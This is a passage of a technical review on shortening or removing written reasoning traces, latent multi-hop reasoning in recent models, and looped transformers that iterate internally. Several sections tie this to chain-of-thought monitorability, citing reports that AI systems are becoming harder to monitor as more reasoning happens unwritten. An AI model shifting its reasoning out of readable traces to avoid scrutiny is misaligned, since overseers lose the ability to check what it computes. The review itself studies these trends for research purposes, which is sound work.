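Deleting a 246-token trace eight tokens at a time requires 31 passes through the data, or roughly 4 billion training tokens. Each takes three times as many operations as a token at inference, so the model would have to answer about 50 million multiplication problems to save as much compute as removing the trace used. Training can also fail. Of two 9 × 9 runs that differed only in their random seed, one never recovered from a drop in accuracy. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight prevented even the 7 × 7 model from learning the task.

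### Why gradual removal helps

Later work found other ways to teach a network multiplication without a reasoning trace. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), reversing the answer's digits left accuracy at 0%, and adding layers as well raised it to only 8.7%. Also adding more easy examples to the training data raised accuracy to 99.9%.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a model that had learned to multiply from written steps but no longer wrote them. It computed products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them to compute the answer. Ordinary training doesn't produce this method. But when the researchers added a second training goal, predicting the running sum from the network's internal values, a model learned multiplication without any written steps.

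*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models can discover several hidden steps on their own. The task was to find a path through a graph, and a model received a useful training signal only if it got every step right. Models ranging from small transformers to large pre-trained ones learned to plan fewer steps ahead than models in earlier work that used a curriculum. With the curriculum, even small models planned at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. A network can therefore compute more in a single pass than it is likely to learn from final answers alone. Written steps, easy examples and running sums all provide the guidance that final answers lack.

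Other methods keep the intermediate steps but represent them as internal vectors instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each of these steps separately, which makes training more stable. These models still do extra computation for each problem, as recurrent networks do.

### Shortening the trace

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can subtract a small penalty for each token, so that an attempt's score becomes

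c − λn,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens in thousands, and λ is the penalty per thousand tokens. With λ = 0.01, a correct attempt of 4,000 tokens scores 0.96 and one of 12,000 scores 0.88. Training then favours the shorter one.

The same formula can teach a model when to think at all, if it may also answer immediately. Suppose thinking raises the chance of a correct answer from p₀ to p₁ and takes n thousand extra tokens. It improves the expected score only if

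p₁ − p₀ > λn.

An 8,000-token trace must raise the model's solve rate by more than 8 percentage points to be worth the tokens. It is worth using on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time directly and 70% with a trace, but not on one where the rate rises only from 95% to 99%.

A length penalty can also train a model to cut short its attempts at hard problems. If every attempt fails, the shortest one scores best. This is a reason to penalise length only lightly on such problems, as Microsoft AI did.

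Two other methods shorten traces without a length penalty. One is merging, which averages the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of a similar model that answers briefly. In the other, the developer samples several attempts per problem and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one. Moonshot used both for Kimi k1.5 in 2025. Fine-tuning on short correct traces biases the training data, because problems with no short correct attempt drop out or contribute only long traces.

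Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. But comparisons between successive models, including the earlier one on FrontierMath, don't show how much accuracy a model would lose from shorter reasoning alone, because the newer model is also better in other ways.

Experiments that change only the trace give mixed results. When Deng and colleagues deleted only part of the trace for 11 × 11 multiplication, GPT-2 Small was more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with the full trace. It failed when they deleted the whole trace. The voting experiments by Agarwal and colleagues showed that the loss from shortening traces can range from nothing to a great deal depending on the model, so the developer has to measure it for each one.

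Models trained to reason may tolerate shorter written reasoning better than ordinary language models do. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, report that large reasoning models can solve hard problems with close to the compute needed for a direct answer, while ordinary language models' performance collapses when they have to rely on their own reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) similarly finds that GPT-6 Astra tends to choose a correct approach early, work out elementary steps internally and write down only the crucial ones. The traces in that study may partly be explanations made up afterwards, though they helped about as much as native reasoning did. If the finding is right, some of the shortening in recent models comes from doing more in each forward pass.

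### How much current models do without a trace

The UK's AI Security Institute measures this with mathematics problems, rated by how long they would take a strong competition student. Its latest results, from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), show a large jump. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best previously tested model solved problems rated at about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers far faster.

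Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested a narrower ability in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The questions chain facts together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
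|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on chains of four facts. If Gemini made independent mistakes at a constant rate, 60% accuracy on chains of two facts would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four. Its accuracy falls faster than that, which suggests that there is a limit to how many steps it can do without writing them out, though the longer questions also use somewhat different facts. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

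Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with help from filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The numbers in the count contain no information about the problem, but the network runs on each of them and can use those positions for extra work in parallel. Filler therefore adds inference compute without adding written reasoning. It can't increase the number of steps the model can do one after another, because the count is fixed in advance and so can't carry results back to the first layer.

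Growth in single-pass reasoning seems to come more from larger or better pre-trained models than from reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Epoch AI said that single-pass reasoning appeared to be growing exponentially and that reinforcement learning didn't seem to be the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the pre-trained model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it falls as the loss does. In that study, reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their traces.

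This doesn't isolate model size, because more or better data also lowers perplexity. Newer models aren't always better at answering without written reasoning. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's chains of facts. If size is the main cause, the saving in compute may be small, because a model with three times as many parameters that needs a third as many tokens performs about the same number of operations per answer. However, the user would wait about 42% less under the square-root rule for generation speed.

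### Which tasks compress

A model learns to answer without written reasoning more easily when a task uses the same steps across inputs. Joining the last letters of words always takes the same operation, and a judge can apply similar criteria to most pairs of responses, so the model can learn one procedure for each task. Word problems combine their steps in a different order each time, which may be why accuracy fell more on them than on multiplication.

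The reasoning steps also have to fit within the network's depth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. A network with 100 layers can therefore apply at most 100 layers in sequence before it writes a token, while a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of this limit based on the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

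A long trace can still compress well if many of its steps are independent. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers, for example, involves 81 independent single-digit products. In Greenblatt's experiments, accuracy fell sharply when a sequential step followed parallel ones. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as an age and an atomic number, 89% of the time. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 36%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 86% to 7%.

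Recalling facts seems to use up much of the model's available depth. When Greenblatt supplied the facts in tables and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed two-step and three-step chains perfectly and four-step chains more than 75% of the time. A developer may therefore be able to remove the written reasoning from a task that looks up facts in the prompt, but not from an equally long task that relies on stored knowledge.

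### Testing for harm

A developer can find out what a model loses in compression by testing it on the same questions before and after, grouped by how many steps they require and how rare their type is. The questions should include problems longer than any in the compression data. If accuracy holds on short, common problems but drops on long or rare ones, the model has probably stored shortcuts for the usual cases.

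An overall average can hide a large drop in accuracy on long questions. Suppose 90% of the questions are short. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98% on the short questions and from 90% to 50% on the long ones, the average falls by only about 5 points, from 98.1% to 93.2%.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives an example of how to design such a test, using logic problems that require 4 to 32 steps. GPT-4o's accuracy was near chance by 8 steps and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 20, so a test that stopped at 6 would have missed both failures. The study used 30 problems at each depth, which is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a modest drop. At around 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 problems and about 3 with 300.

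The results for both 2024 methods depend heavily on the choice of test questions. Deng and colleagues trained and tested each multiplication model on numbers of one length, so 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers doesn't show whether the model can multiply shorter or longer ones. Yu, Xu and colleagues tested their compressed judge on an unfamiliar benchmark, where it agreed with people 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method and 68.1% for GPT-4 answering directly. The compressed judge still did worse than GPT-4 on questions about reasoning, coding and extracting information, so a developer could use it for other subjects and keep written reasoning for these.

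## Training recurrent networks that solve harder problems by iterating longer

Without written reasoning, an ordinary transformer can do no more steps in sequence than its layers allow. A recurrent network avoids this limit by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call transformers of this kind looped transformers. Each iteration computes

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x),

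where x is the problem, f is the block, and z(t) is the state, a large set of numbers that the network has computed after t iterations. A few final layers then turn the state into an answer.

Running the recurrent block for more iterations than in training may help because every iteration uses the same weights. Training therefore has to find a single step that makes progress from wherever the previous one stopped, and that step may keep working on problems that need more iterations. A developer could then train on small problems, which take little compute, and use more iterations only for large ones.

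### Moving through a graph one step at a time

Suppose roads connect town A to B, A to C, B to D, D to E, E to F, and G to H. The task is to find every town a driver can reach from A. The input x lists the roads and identifies A as the start. At each iteration, the block marks A, keeps all existing marks, and marks every neighbour of a marked town.

| Iterations | Marked towns |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
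| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 5 or more | no change |

Repeating the same step 400 times would find a town 400 roads away. A network with four separate layers, each passing information only between neighbouring towns, would miss any town more than four roads from A.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped transformer in which each node could read only its own state and its neighbours'. Accuracy was at chance until there were enough iterations to cross the graph, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect. Mazes work the same way, with open squares as the nodes.

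Such a network has to learn the marking rule from problems and answers alone. The step it learns often works for the number of iterations used in training but fails if the network runs slightly longer.

### The first experiments and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. In one task, prefix sums, each output digit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise, so 10011 becomes 11101. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, used the same tasks with much larger test problems.

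| Task | Training problems | Tests in 2021 | Tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 digits | 40 and 44 digits | 512 digits |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59 and 201 × 201 |
| Chess puzzles | the 600,000 easiest | the next 100,000 | up to rank 1.1 million |

With 11 iterations, the 2021 networks solved 35% of the 40-digit strings, compared with 23% for ordinary networks of the same depth. With more iterations, they could solve over 90% of the longer strings. Adding layers to ordinary networks didn't have this effect, and even with up to 528 layers, the best result was 53% on 40 digits and 27% on 44. On the larger mazes, networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. The gains in chess were modest, and a puzzle that people find hard doesn't necessarily require more steps.

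These earlier networks couldn't solve much harder problems, and they solved none of the 512-digit strings. When Bansal and colleagues ran them for many more iterations, accuracy often collapsed, even on problems the networks had already solved. They called this overthinking.

### The training recipe

Bansal and colleagues introduced two of the remedies below, re-injection and the progressive loss. Later work added more ways to vary the iterations and stabilise the update.

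1. **Re-inject the input.** The block receives x at every iteration, instead of only at the start. Small errors build up in the state over many iterations, and the block can use x to repair them. If an error erased every mark on the road map, a block that still had x could mark A again and rebuild the rest. A block that had only the empty state would have nothing to work from.
2. **Vary the number of iterations in training.** If every problem gets exactly 30 iterations, the block can learn behaviour tied to that number, such as producing the answer only at the end. Chen instead draws the number at random for each training step, for example between 1 and 12.
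3. **Add a progressive loss.** The program runs the network for a random number of iterations n, treats the resulting state as a fresh starting point, and trains the block to reach the answer in k more. The total loss is (1 − α) × (loss after a full run) + α × (loss from the partial start). This teaches the block to improve a half-finished or damaged state.
4. **Stabilise the update.** Chen mixes each new state with the old one, using a learned gate that initially keeps 88% of the old state. After 12 iterations, about 22% of the original signal remains, compared with 0.02% if the gate kept half each time. Training can therefore still adjust the early iterations. Without the gate, accuracy on harder graphs ranged from 62% to 76% between runs that differed only in their random seed.

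With re-injection and the progressive loss, Bansal and colleagues' networks solved prefix sums for 97% of 512-digit strings after about 200 iterations. Without the progressive loss, they needed about twice as many iterations to reach the same accuracy. With both, the networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Removing the progressive loss lowered this to 83%, and every version without re-injection failed. The best value of α was 1 for prefix sums and 0.01 for mazes, so it has to be tuned for each task.

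Their networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the other 26 answers had only one wrong pixel. A maze this size takes about 2,000 iterations. Because the image is also much larger, solving it takes over 10,000 times as many operations as solving a training maze. A conventional search program needs only a few operations per square, so these networks are inefficient maze solvers, but they are useful as evidence of what training can discover.

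To test whether the networks kept using the input, Bansal and colleagues replaced the state for one maze with the state for another. Networks with re-injection returned to the solution of the input maze. They also recovered after the researchers set the whole state to zero.

Chen found that scoring the answer after every iteration consistently hurt performance on harder graphs in all but the smallest networks. In the early iterations, information from distant nodes hasn't arrived yet, so a network can do well on the extra scores only by guessing from local clues.

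### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed path independence as a general explanation for why some networks benefit from more iterations. A computation is path independent if it ends in the same place wherever it starts. For example, repeating the update z → (z + 1)/2 approaches 1 from any starting value, while the result of repeating z → z + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

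The marking rule for the road map isn't path independent. If G gets a mark by mistake, the mark stays and spreads to H. A better rule gives each town a number. A is always 0, and every other town takes a number one higher than the lowest among its neighbours, up to a maximum of 8. Whatever the starting numbers, after eight iterations F has a 4, because it is four roads from A, and G and H have an 8, which means they can't be reached from A. More iterations therefore correct earlier mistakes.

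To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on a problem, then ran it on the same problem again, starting from the final state it had reached on a different problem. The closer the two results, the higher the score. Across several tasks, including mazes and prefix sums, networks with high scores were more accurate when run for far more iterations than in training. Path-dependent networks got worse when run for more iterations than in training.

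The researchers also changed path independence directly. On prefix sums, starting training runs from random states increased path independence and improved results on longer strings. Penalizing path independence made those results worse. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation that path independence helps, though any such change to training may have other effects too.

### What drove the puzzle solvers of 2025

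In 2025, two small recursive networks outscored large language models on hard puzzles. The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It alternates between two small networks, updating one more often than the other. Its developers compared this to brain activity at different frequencies.

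Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced it with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer y and a separate working state z:

1. The network updates z six times, using the puzzle, y and the current z.
2. It updates y once, using z.
3. It repeats both steps three times, which completes one round.
4. After each round, training scores y against the correct answer, then starts the next round from the current y and z. There are at most 16 rounds.

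One round applies 42 layers, so a full run applies 672. TRM scored 87% on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the scores were 45% and 40%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested versions of TRM on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
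| 12 layers applied per round instead of 42 | 73.7% |
| Training adjusts only the last update of z and of y | 56.5% |

The last row is close to the score of HRM, which was trained in a similar way, so most of TRM's advantage on Sudoku comes from training through a whole cycle of updates. HRM's developers justified their shortcut by assuming that the state had stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that it was still changing substantially. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) notes that a version with more working states scored only 77.6%.

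ARC Prize's separate analysis of HRM, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports it, found that scoring repeated rounds raised accuracy on ARC-AGI from 19% to 39%. Alternating between two networks added only about 3 points over an ordinary network. The gain from scoring repeated rounds seems to conflict with Chen's finding that intermediate scores do harm. But a round in these puzzle solvers contains dozens of layers and can produce a useful draft, while a single iteration in Chen's network moves information by only one edge.

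The two puzzle solvers show that a small network can learn a great deal by reusing its weights, but not that it can solve harder puzzles by running longer. Their test puzzles were about as hard as their training puzzles, and the solvers ran for no more rounds than the training limit. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both solvers also relied on about 1,000 altered copies of each training example.

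### Harder problems and longer inputs

A problem can become harder because it takes more steps or because the input gets larger. Viakhirev and colleagues separated the two by fixing the input size and varying the number of empty squares in a Sudoku, the distance across a 16-node graph, or how far a carry had to travel in an addition. More iterations provide the extra steps these problems require. When they enlarged the graphs instead, models that did well at the training sizes failed, because a recurrent block can depend on the input's size no matter how many times it runs. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks probably avoided this failure because their layers apply the same local operation everywhere in the image.

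The researchers trained models with 16 iterations and tested them with up to 128. They measured whether a tiny disturbance to the state shrank with each iteration (settling), grew (drifting) or did neither. The main way to make a model settle was a penalty on the last change in the state,

‖z(T) − z(T−1)‖,

where T is the number of iterations in training. This trains the block to leave a finished answer alone. The results depended on the task:

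- On Sudokus harder than any in training, the model with the penalty improved from 19% after 16 iterations to 34% with more. Without the penalty, it never got above 3%.
- On graphs, the model with the penalty stayed at 92% throughout. Without it, accuracy was 97% at its best but fell by up to 37 points after 128 iterations.
- On addition, a plain recurrent model reached 12% on longer carries. Adding only the penalty raised this to 88%, with no loss from further iterations.

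The Sudoku figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test puzzles to choose the best number of iterations. They also accepted any valid solution, and only 6% of the puzzles had a unique one. The penalty had no effect on one architecture and stopped another from learning its training problems.

Settling protects an answer because the answer can't change once the state's remaining movement is smaller than its distance to the nearest state with a different answer. Suppose the latest change is 0.01 and each later change is 10% smaller than the one before. The state can then move at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 further, so the answer is safe if the nearest state with a different answer is 0.5 away. Among 164 runs that had learned their training problems, none of the 17 that settled lost more than 0.4 points from extra iterations. Settling protects wrong answers equally well, and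 the version that settled most strongly, which ignored the Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, solved no puzzles.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, proved when extra loops help in a simplified transformer that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance that information has travelled. After t loops, the state is

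H(t) = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E).

P describes one step along the graph's edges, E connects every node equally to every other, and γ is a number learned in training. With γ = 1, the model would follow the edges further and further. But if some of the training graphs are too large for information to spread fully, a slightly smaller γ reduces the average error, so the model learns that value.

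This small bias grows quickly when the model runs for longer, because each extra loop roughly cubes the factor multiplying the bracket. If the factor is 99% at the end of training, it falls to about 97%, 91%, 76%, 44% and 9% over the next five loops. E then dominates, and the model starts to connect nodes that have no path between them. The model therefore works only within a limited range of loop counts. A model trained with three loops on paths of four nodes solved paths of 16 nodes perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

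Yang and colleagues' guarantee depends on K, the number of training loops, and H, the number of loops needed for the hardest training graphs. For large H, the number of extra loops guaranteed to be safe grows in proportion to H × 3^(K−H). If training succeeds, one more training loop therefore roughly triples that number. In practice, models with six or eight loops learned poorly from one common starting point when given the same compute as four-loop models. Ten times more compute was enough for six loops but not for eight.

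The proof assumes unlimited training data and test graphs with the same number of nodes as the training graphs. The model also receives the graph only once, at the start. A block with re-injection receives the graph again at every loop and could use it to correct its state, so the upper limit may not apply.

Longer inputs remain difficult even with re-injection. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps between their owners. The recurrent models ran for one iteration per swap. The table gives the share of problems in which a model placed all five balls correctly.

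| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, similar training compute | 28.1% | 0% | about 0% |
| Recurrent, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary transformer, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0% | about 0% |
| Recurrent, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |

Recurrence extends the range of input lengths a model can handle, but the one-layer model's accuracy fell from 90.6% on about 15 swaps to 4.6% on 20–40. If it made independent mistakes at a constant rate per swap, it would still get about 82% on 30 swaps, so something in the learned procedure stops working on longer inputs.

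One cause is how the input represents position. When Jung and colleagues numbered the positions in the usual way, accuracy on 11–19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18%, because longer inputs contain position numbers the block was not trained on. Writing each swap as a short sentence instead of a single token reduced accuracy to 0.3%. More iterations helped only a little. For one medium-sized model, running 25% more iterations than swaps raised accuracy on 20–40 swaps from 20% to 29%, while running three times as many gave 24%.

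*DART* (2026) points to another obstacle in moving from easy to hard problems, the vast number of wrong solutions relative to right ones. A 512-digit prefix sum has 2⁵¹² possible outputs, only one of them correct. A network trained on 32-digit strings never encounters most of the errors it could make.

### When the state should keep changing

A recurrent network that solves mazes should settle into a fixed state once it finds the solution, because the solution doesn't change. In a weather simulation, each iteration represents an hour or a day, so the state has to keep changing for the model to keep forecasting. Extra iterations produce forecasts for later times and don't improve the earlier ones.

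In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) studied this case with Rule 30, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, but the pattern is chaotic, so one wrong cell soon makes much of the row wrong. They trained looped transformers to do 1 to 12 updates, with one iteration per update, then ran them for longer.

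Plain looped transformers became unreliable after 18 to 31 updates, and re-injecting the input didn't help. Multiplying the old state by 0.9 at each update, with no other change, made 99.6% of rows fully correct after 60 updates. This decay shrinks small errors while the block keeps computing the next row. On its own, a factor of 0.9 would halve an error in 6.6 iterations, close to the 6 that Kavuncu and Hafez measured. In the plain model, halving an error took 39 iterations.

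But a fixed decay doesn't help a model remember earlier rows. A gate that selected what to keep based on the current state raised correct recall from 54% to 71%. Combining the gate with the fixed decay removed this gain, and only two of five runs with both stayed accurate through 60 updates.

A developer therefore has to decide what an iteration represents before choosing how to stabilise the network. If the answer doesn't depend on the number of iterations, as in Sudoku or maze solving, a penalty that makes the state settle is suitable. If each iteration represents one step of a process, the network should damp its errors while its state keeps changing, and the number of iterations has to match the number of steps the question asks about.

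### Deciding when to stop

A network that settles doesn't need a precise stopping rule, since the developer can run more iterations than needed and accept some wasted compute. Other networks need a way to stop before overthinking begins.

Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer from whichever iteration had the highest confidence. This requires running all the iterations first, so it saves no compute. Bansal and colleagues found that it reduced overthinking only slightly.

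A network can also learn when to stop. HRM and TRM do this during training, when HRM averaged fewer than two rounds per Sudoku instead of 16. In tests, both use all 16 rounds to get the best accuracy. Learned stopping is less reliable on problems harder than those in training. When Chen tested an older recurrent transformer with a learned stopping rule, the number of iterations barely increased as the graphs got harder, and accuracy fell to chance once the path was eight edges long.

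A third approach stops when the output probabilities barely change from one iteration to the next. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), this often stopped the model too early. A model that gives four answers similar probabilities may keep doing so for several iterations while it computes an intermediate step. Kohli and colleagues therefore also required the model to be confident, which matched the number of iterations to the difficulty of the problem much better. This rule still fails if the model becomes confident in a wrong answer and does not change it.

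### Iterating inside a language model

Recurrent depth could help language models follow chains of facts, like those in Greenblatt's tests, without writing out the intermediate steps. An ordinary transformer may store the second fact of a chain in early layers, and by the time it finds the first fact, it has already passed those layers. A looped transformer goes through the same layers again, so it can still use the second fact.

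Kohli and colleagues tested this with small four-layer models trained from scratch on invented facts. Some of the facts never appeared in a chain during training. An ordinary model never learned to combine these facts, however long it trained, but a model that ran its layers twice did. Running the layers four times reduced the training needed from 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

They then tested longer chains, adding them to the training data as each model mastered shorter ones. The model trained with eight iterations learned chains of up to 16 facts, or two per iteration, and could follow chains of 24 when given more iterations at test time. The model trained with six iterations learned chains of up to 13 facts and could follow chains of 17 with more iterations. Models trained with four or fewer gained nothing from extra iterations. Varying the number of iterations between 2 and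 8 during training let the model learn longer chains and made it less prone to overthinking, but it still stopped improving on new lengths at about 15 iterations. Re-injecting the input didn't solve the problem in this task.

These models have one advantage over real language models in having far fewer facts to store, 40,000 in the first experiment and 2,000 in the one with longer chains. Reusing weights saves memory but leaves fewer weights for storing knowledge. Kohli and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained larger models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. At the same effective depth, looped models were better suited to reasoning than ordinary ones but worse at memorising and predicting text.

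In 2025, Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a recurrent block between ordinary opening and closing layers. Zhu and colleagues also built recurrence into large-scale pre-training that year with their Ouro models. Both teams varied the number of iterations during training.

According to Viakhirev and colleagues, earlier tests of Huginn found only marginal gains from increasing its iterations from 4 to 32, far smaller than the gains from written reasoning. When they followed Huginn's state for 2,585 tokens across seven kinds of task, it didn't settle for any of them, which may explain the small gains. On a simple test of carrying digits, accuracy fell from 69% with 8 iterations to 0% with 32 or more, where the model gave the same wrong token for every input.

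The researchers prevented some of this damage by adding a small set of extra weights, trained to keep the state after 16 to 128 iterations close to the state after 8. Accuracy at copying digits with 128 iterations rose from 0% to 100%, but the model still couldn't solve anything new by running longer.

Models that reason in writing can also become less accurate when they reason for longer. In the same study, the accuracy of an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 82% to 0% as its token budget grew.

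### The cost of an iteration and of a written token

Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters, half of them in the recurrent block. Each iteration takes 3 billion operations per token, and a token written with four iterations takes 15 billion in total. Going from 4 to 32 iterations adds 84 billion operations per token, enough to write 5.6 more tokens at four iterations each. A 100-token answer with 32 iterations takes as much computation as the same answer with four iterations plus 560 tokens of written reasoning. For a single user, waiting time rises in about the same proportion as computation, because the processor must reread the block's weights at each iteration, unless the block is small enough to stay in its fastest memory.

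Iterating can use less memory than writing out reasoning, because each written token adds an entry to the cache that the model reads later, while an iteration can overwrite the previous state. Chen found that the cache for 64 tokens of reasoning in a 24-layer model took up two to three times as much memory as his whole recurrent block. Some designs lack this advantage, such as CoTFormer, a looped transformer that Kavuncu and Hafez also tested. It stores the results of every earlier iteration, so its cache grows with each one.

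An iteration also passes on the whole state, while a written token reduces it to one choice from a fixed vocabulary. Chen argues that this makes early errors easier to correct, since later iterations can still adjust the numbers in the state, whereas a model can't take back a token it has written. But nobody can read the intermediate steps, and developers can't train the block on human explanations as directly as they can train a model to write them.

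For the model in this example, a fifth iteration raises the computation per token from 15 to 18 billion operations. To keep total computation from rising, the model must then reach the same accuracy with a sixth fewer tokens. With 32 iterations, it would need 85% fewer. A developer can measure accuracy at several iteration counts and trace lengths, then choose the combination that reaches the desired accuracy with the fewest operations.

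## Testing whether a trained network is recalling or searching

A network that improves with more iterations may be searching for its answer, or it may be applying the same stored rules more times. A high score doesn't show which. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer plays at grandmaster level without a search program, but its strength could come from a huge store of heuristics or from a search inside its layers. A knight that attacks two pieces at once makes a recognisable shape on the board, so a network can learn to favour that shape without working out what happens next. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) raise the extreme case of a network trained to copy a planner's choices almost perfectly, which would behave like a planner whether or not it planned internally.

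Whether a network is recalling or searching matters because stored heuristics are likely to fail where training data was sparse, while a search can still work out an answer there.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several possible plans, evaluates where each would lead and picks the best. A network can hold a plan without having searched for it, as a commuter does on the way to work. It can also look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others.

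### Four tests and their limits

1. **Give the network more computing time.** A search should benefit from it. But repeated use of heuristics can also improve an answer, and the test doesn't apply to a network that runs only once per move.
2. **Try rare positions.** Memorised answers should fail here. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* is an example of this approach: the 2025 paper uses Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and Horde, in which Black has a different goal. However, a good general heuristic can also work in unfamiliar positions.
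3. **Read future moves from the activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict later moves from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be doing the work itself, so researchers run the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison.
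4. **Change the activations.** If researchers edit the activations to represent a different plan and the network then follows that plan, the plan guides its play. This still doesn't show that the network compared alternatives. For that, researchers have to find rival plans and the mechanism that chooses between them.

### Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the rules and no search program. Its best-studied version has three layers, which run three times before each move.

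The network benefits from extra time. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 version, six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The benefit was largest on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the idle steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them.

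The agent also learned to walk in a circle at times without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles seem to give it extra time to plan. Adding six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of the levels. Its plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them.

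Results on unfamiliar levels are good but uneven. Guez and colleagues trained the agent on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with seven, which lowered its performance by 3.5%. A smaller version lost 18.5%, and an earlier agent with an explicit model of the game had lost 34%. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers so that it could accept larger boards. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training. In simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 squares and failed from 16 × 16 on, regardless of how much computation time it had. Some transfer to larger boards would be expected even from a purely local heuristic, because the network applies the same weights at every square.

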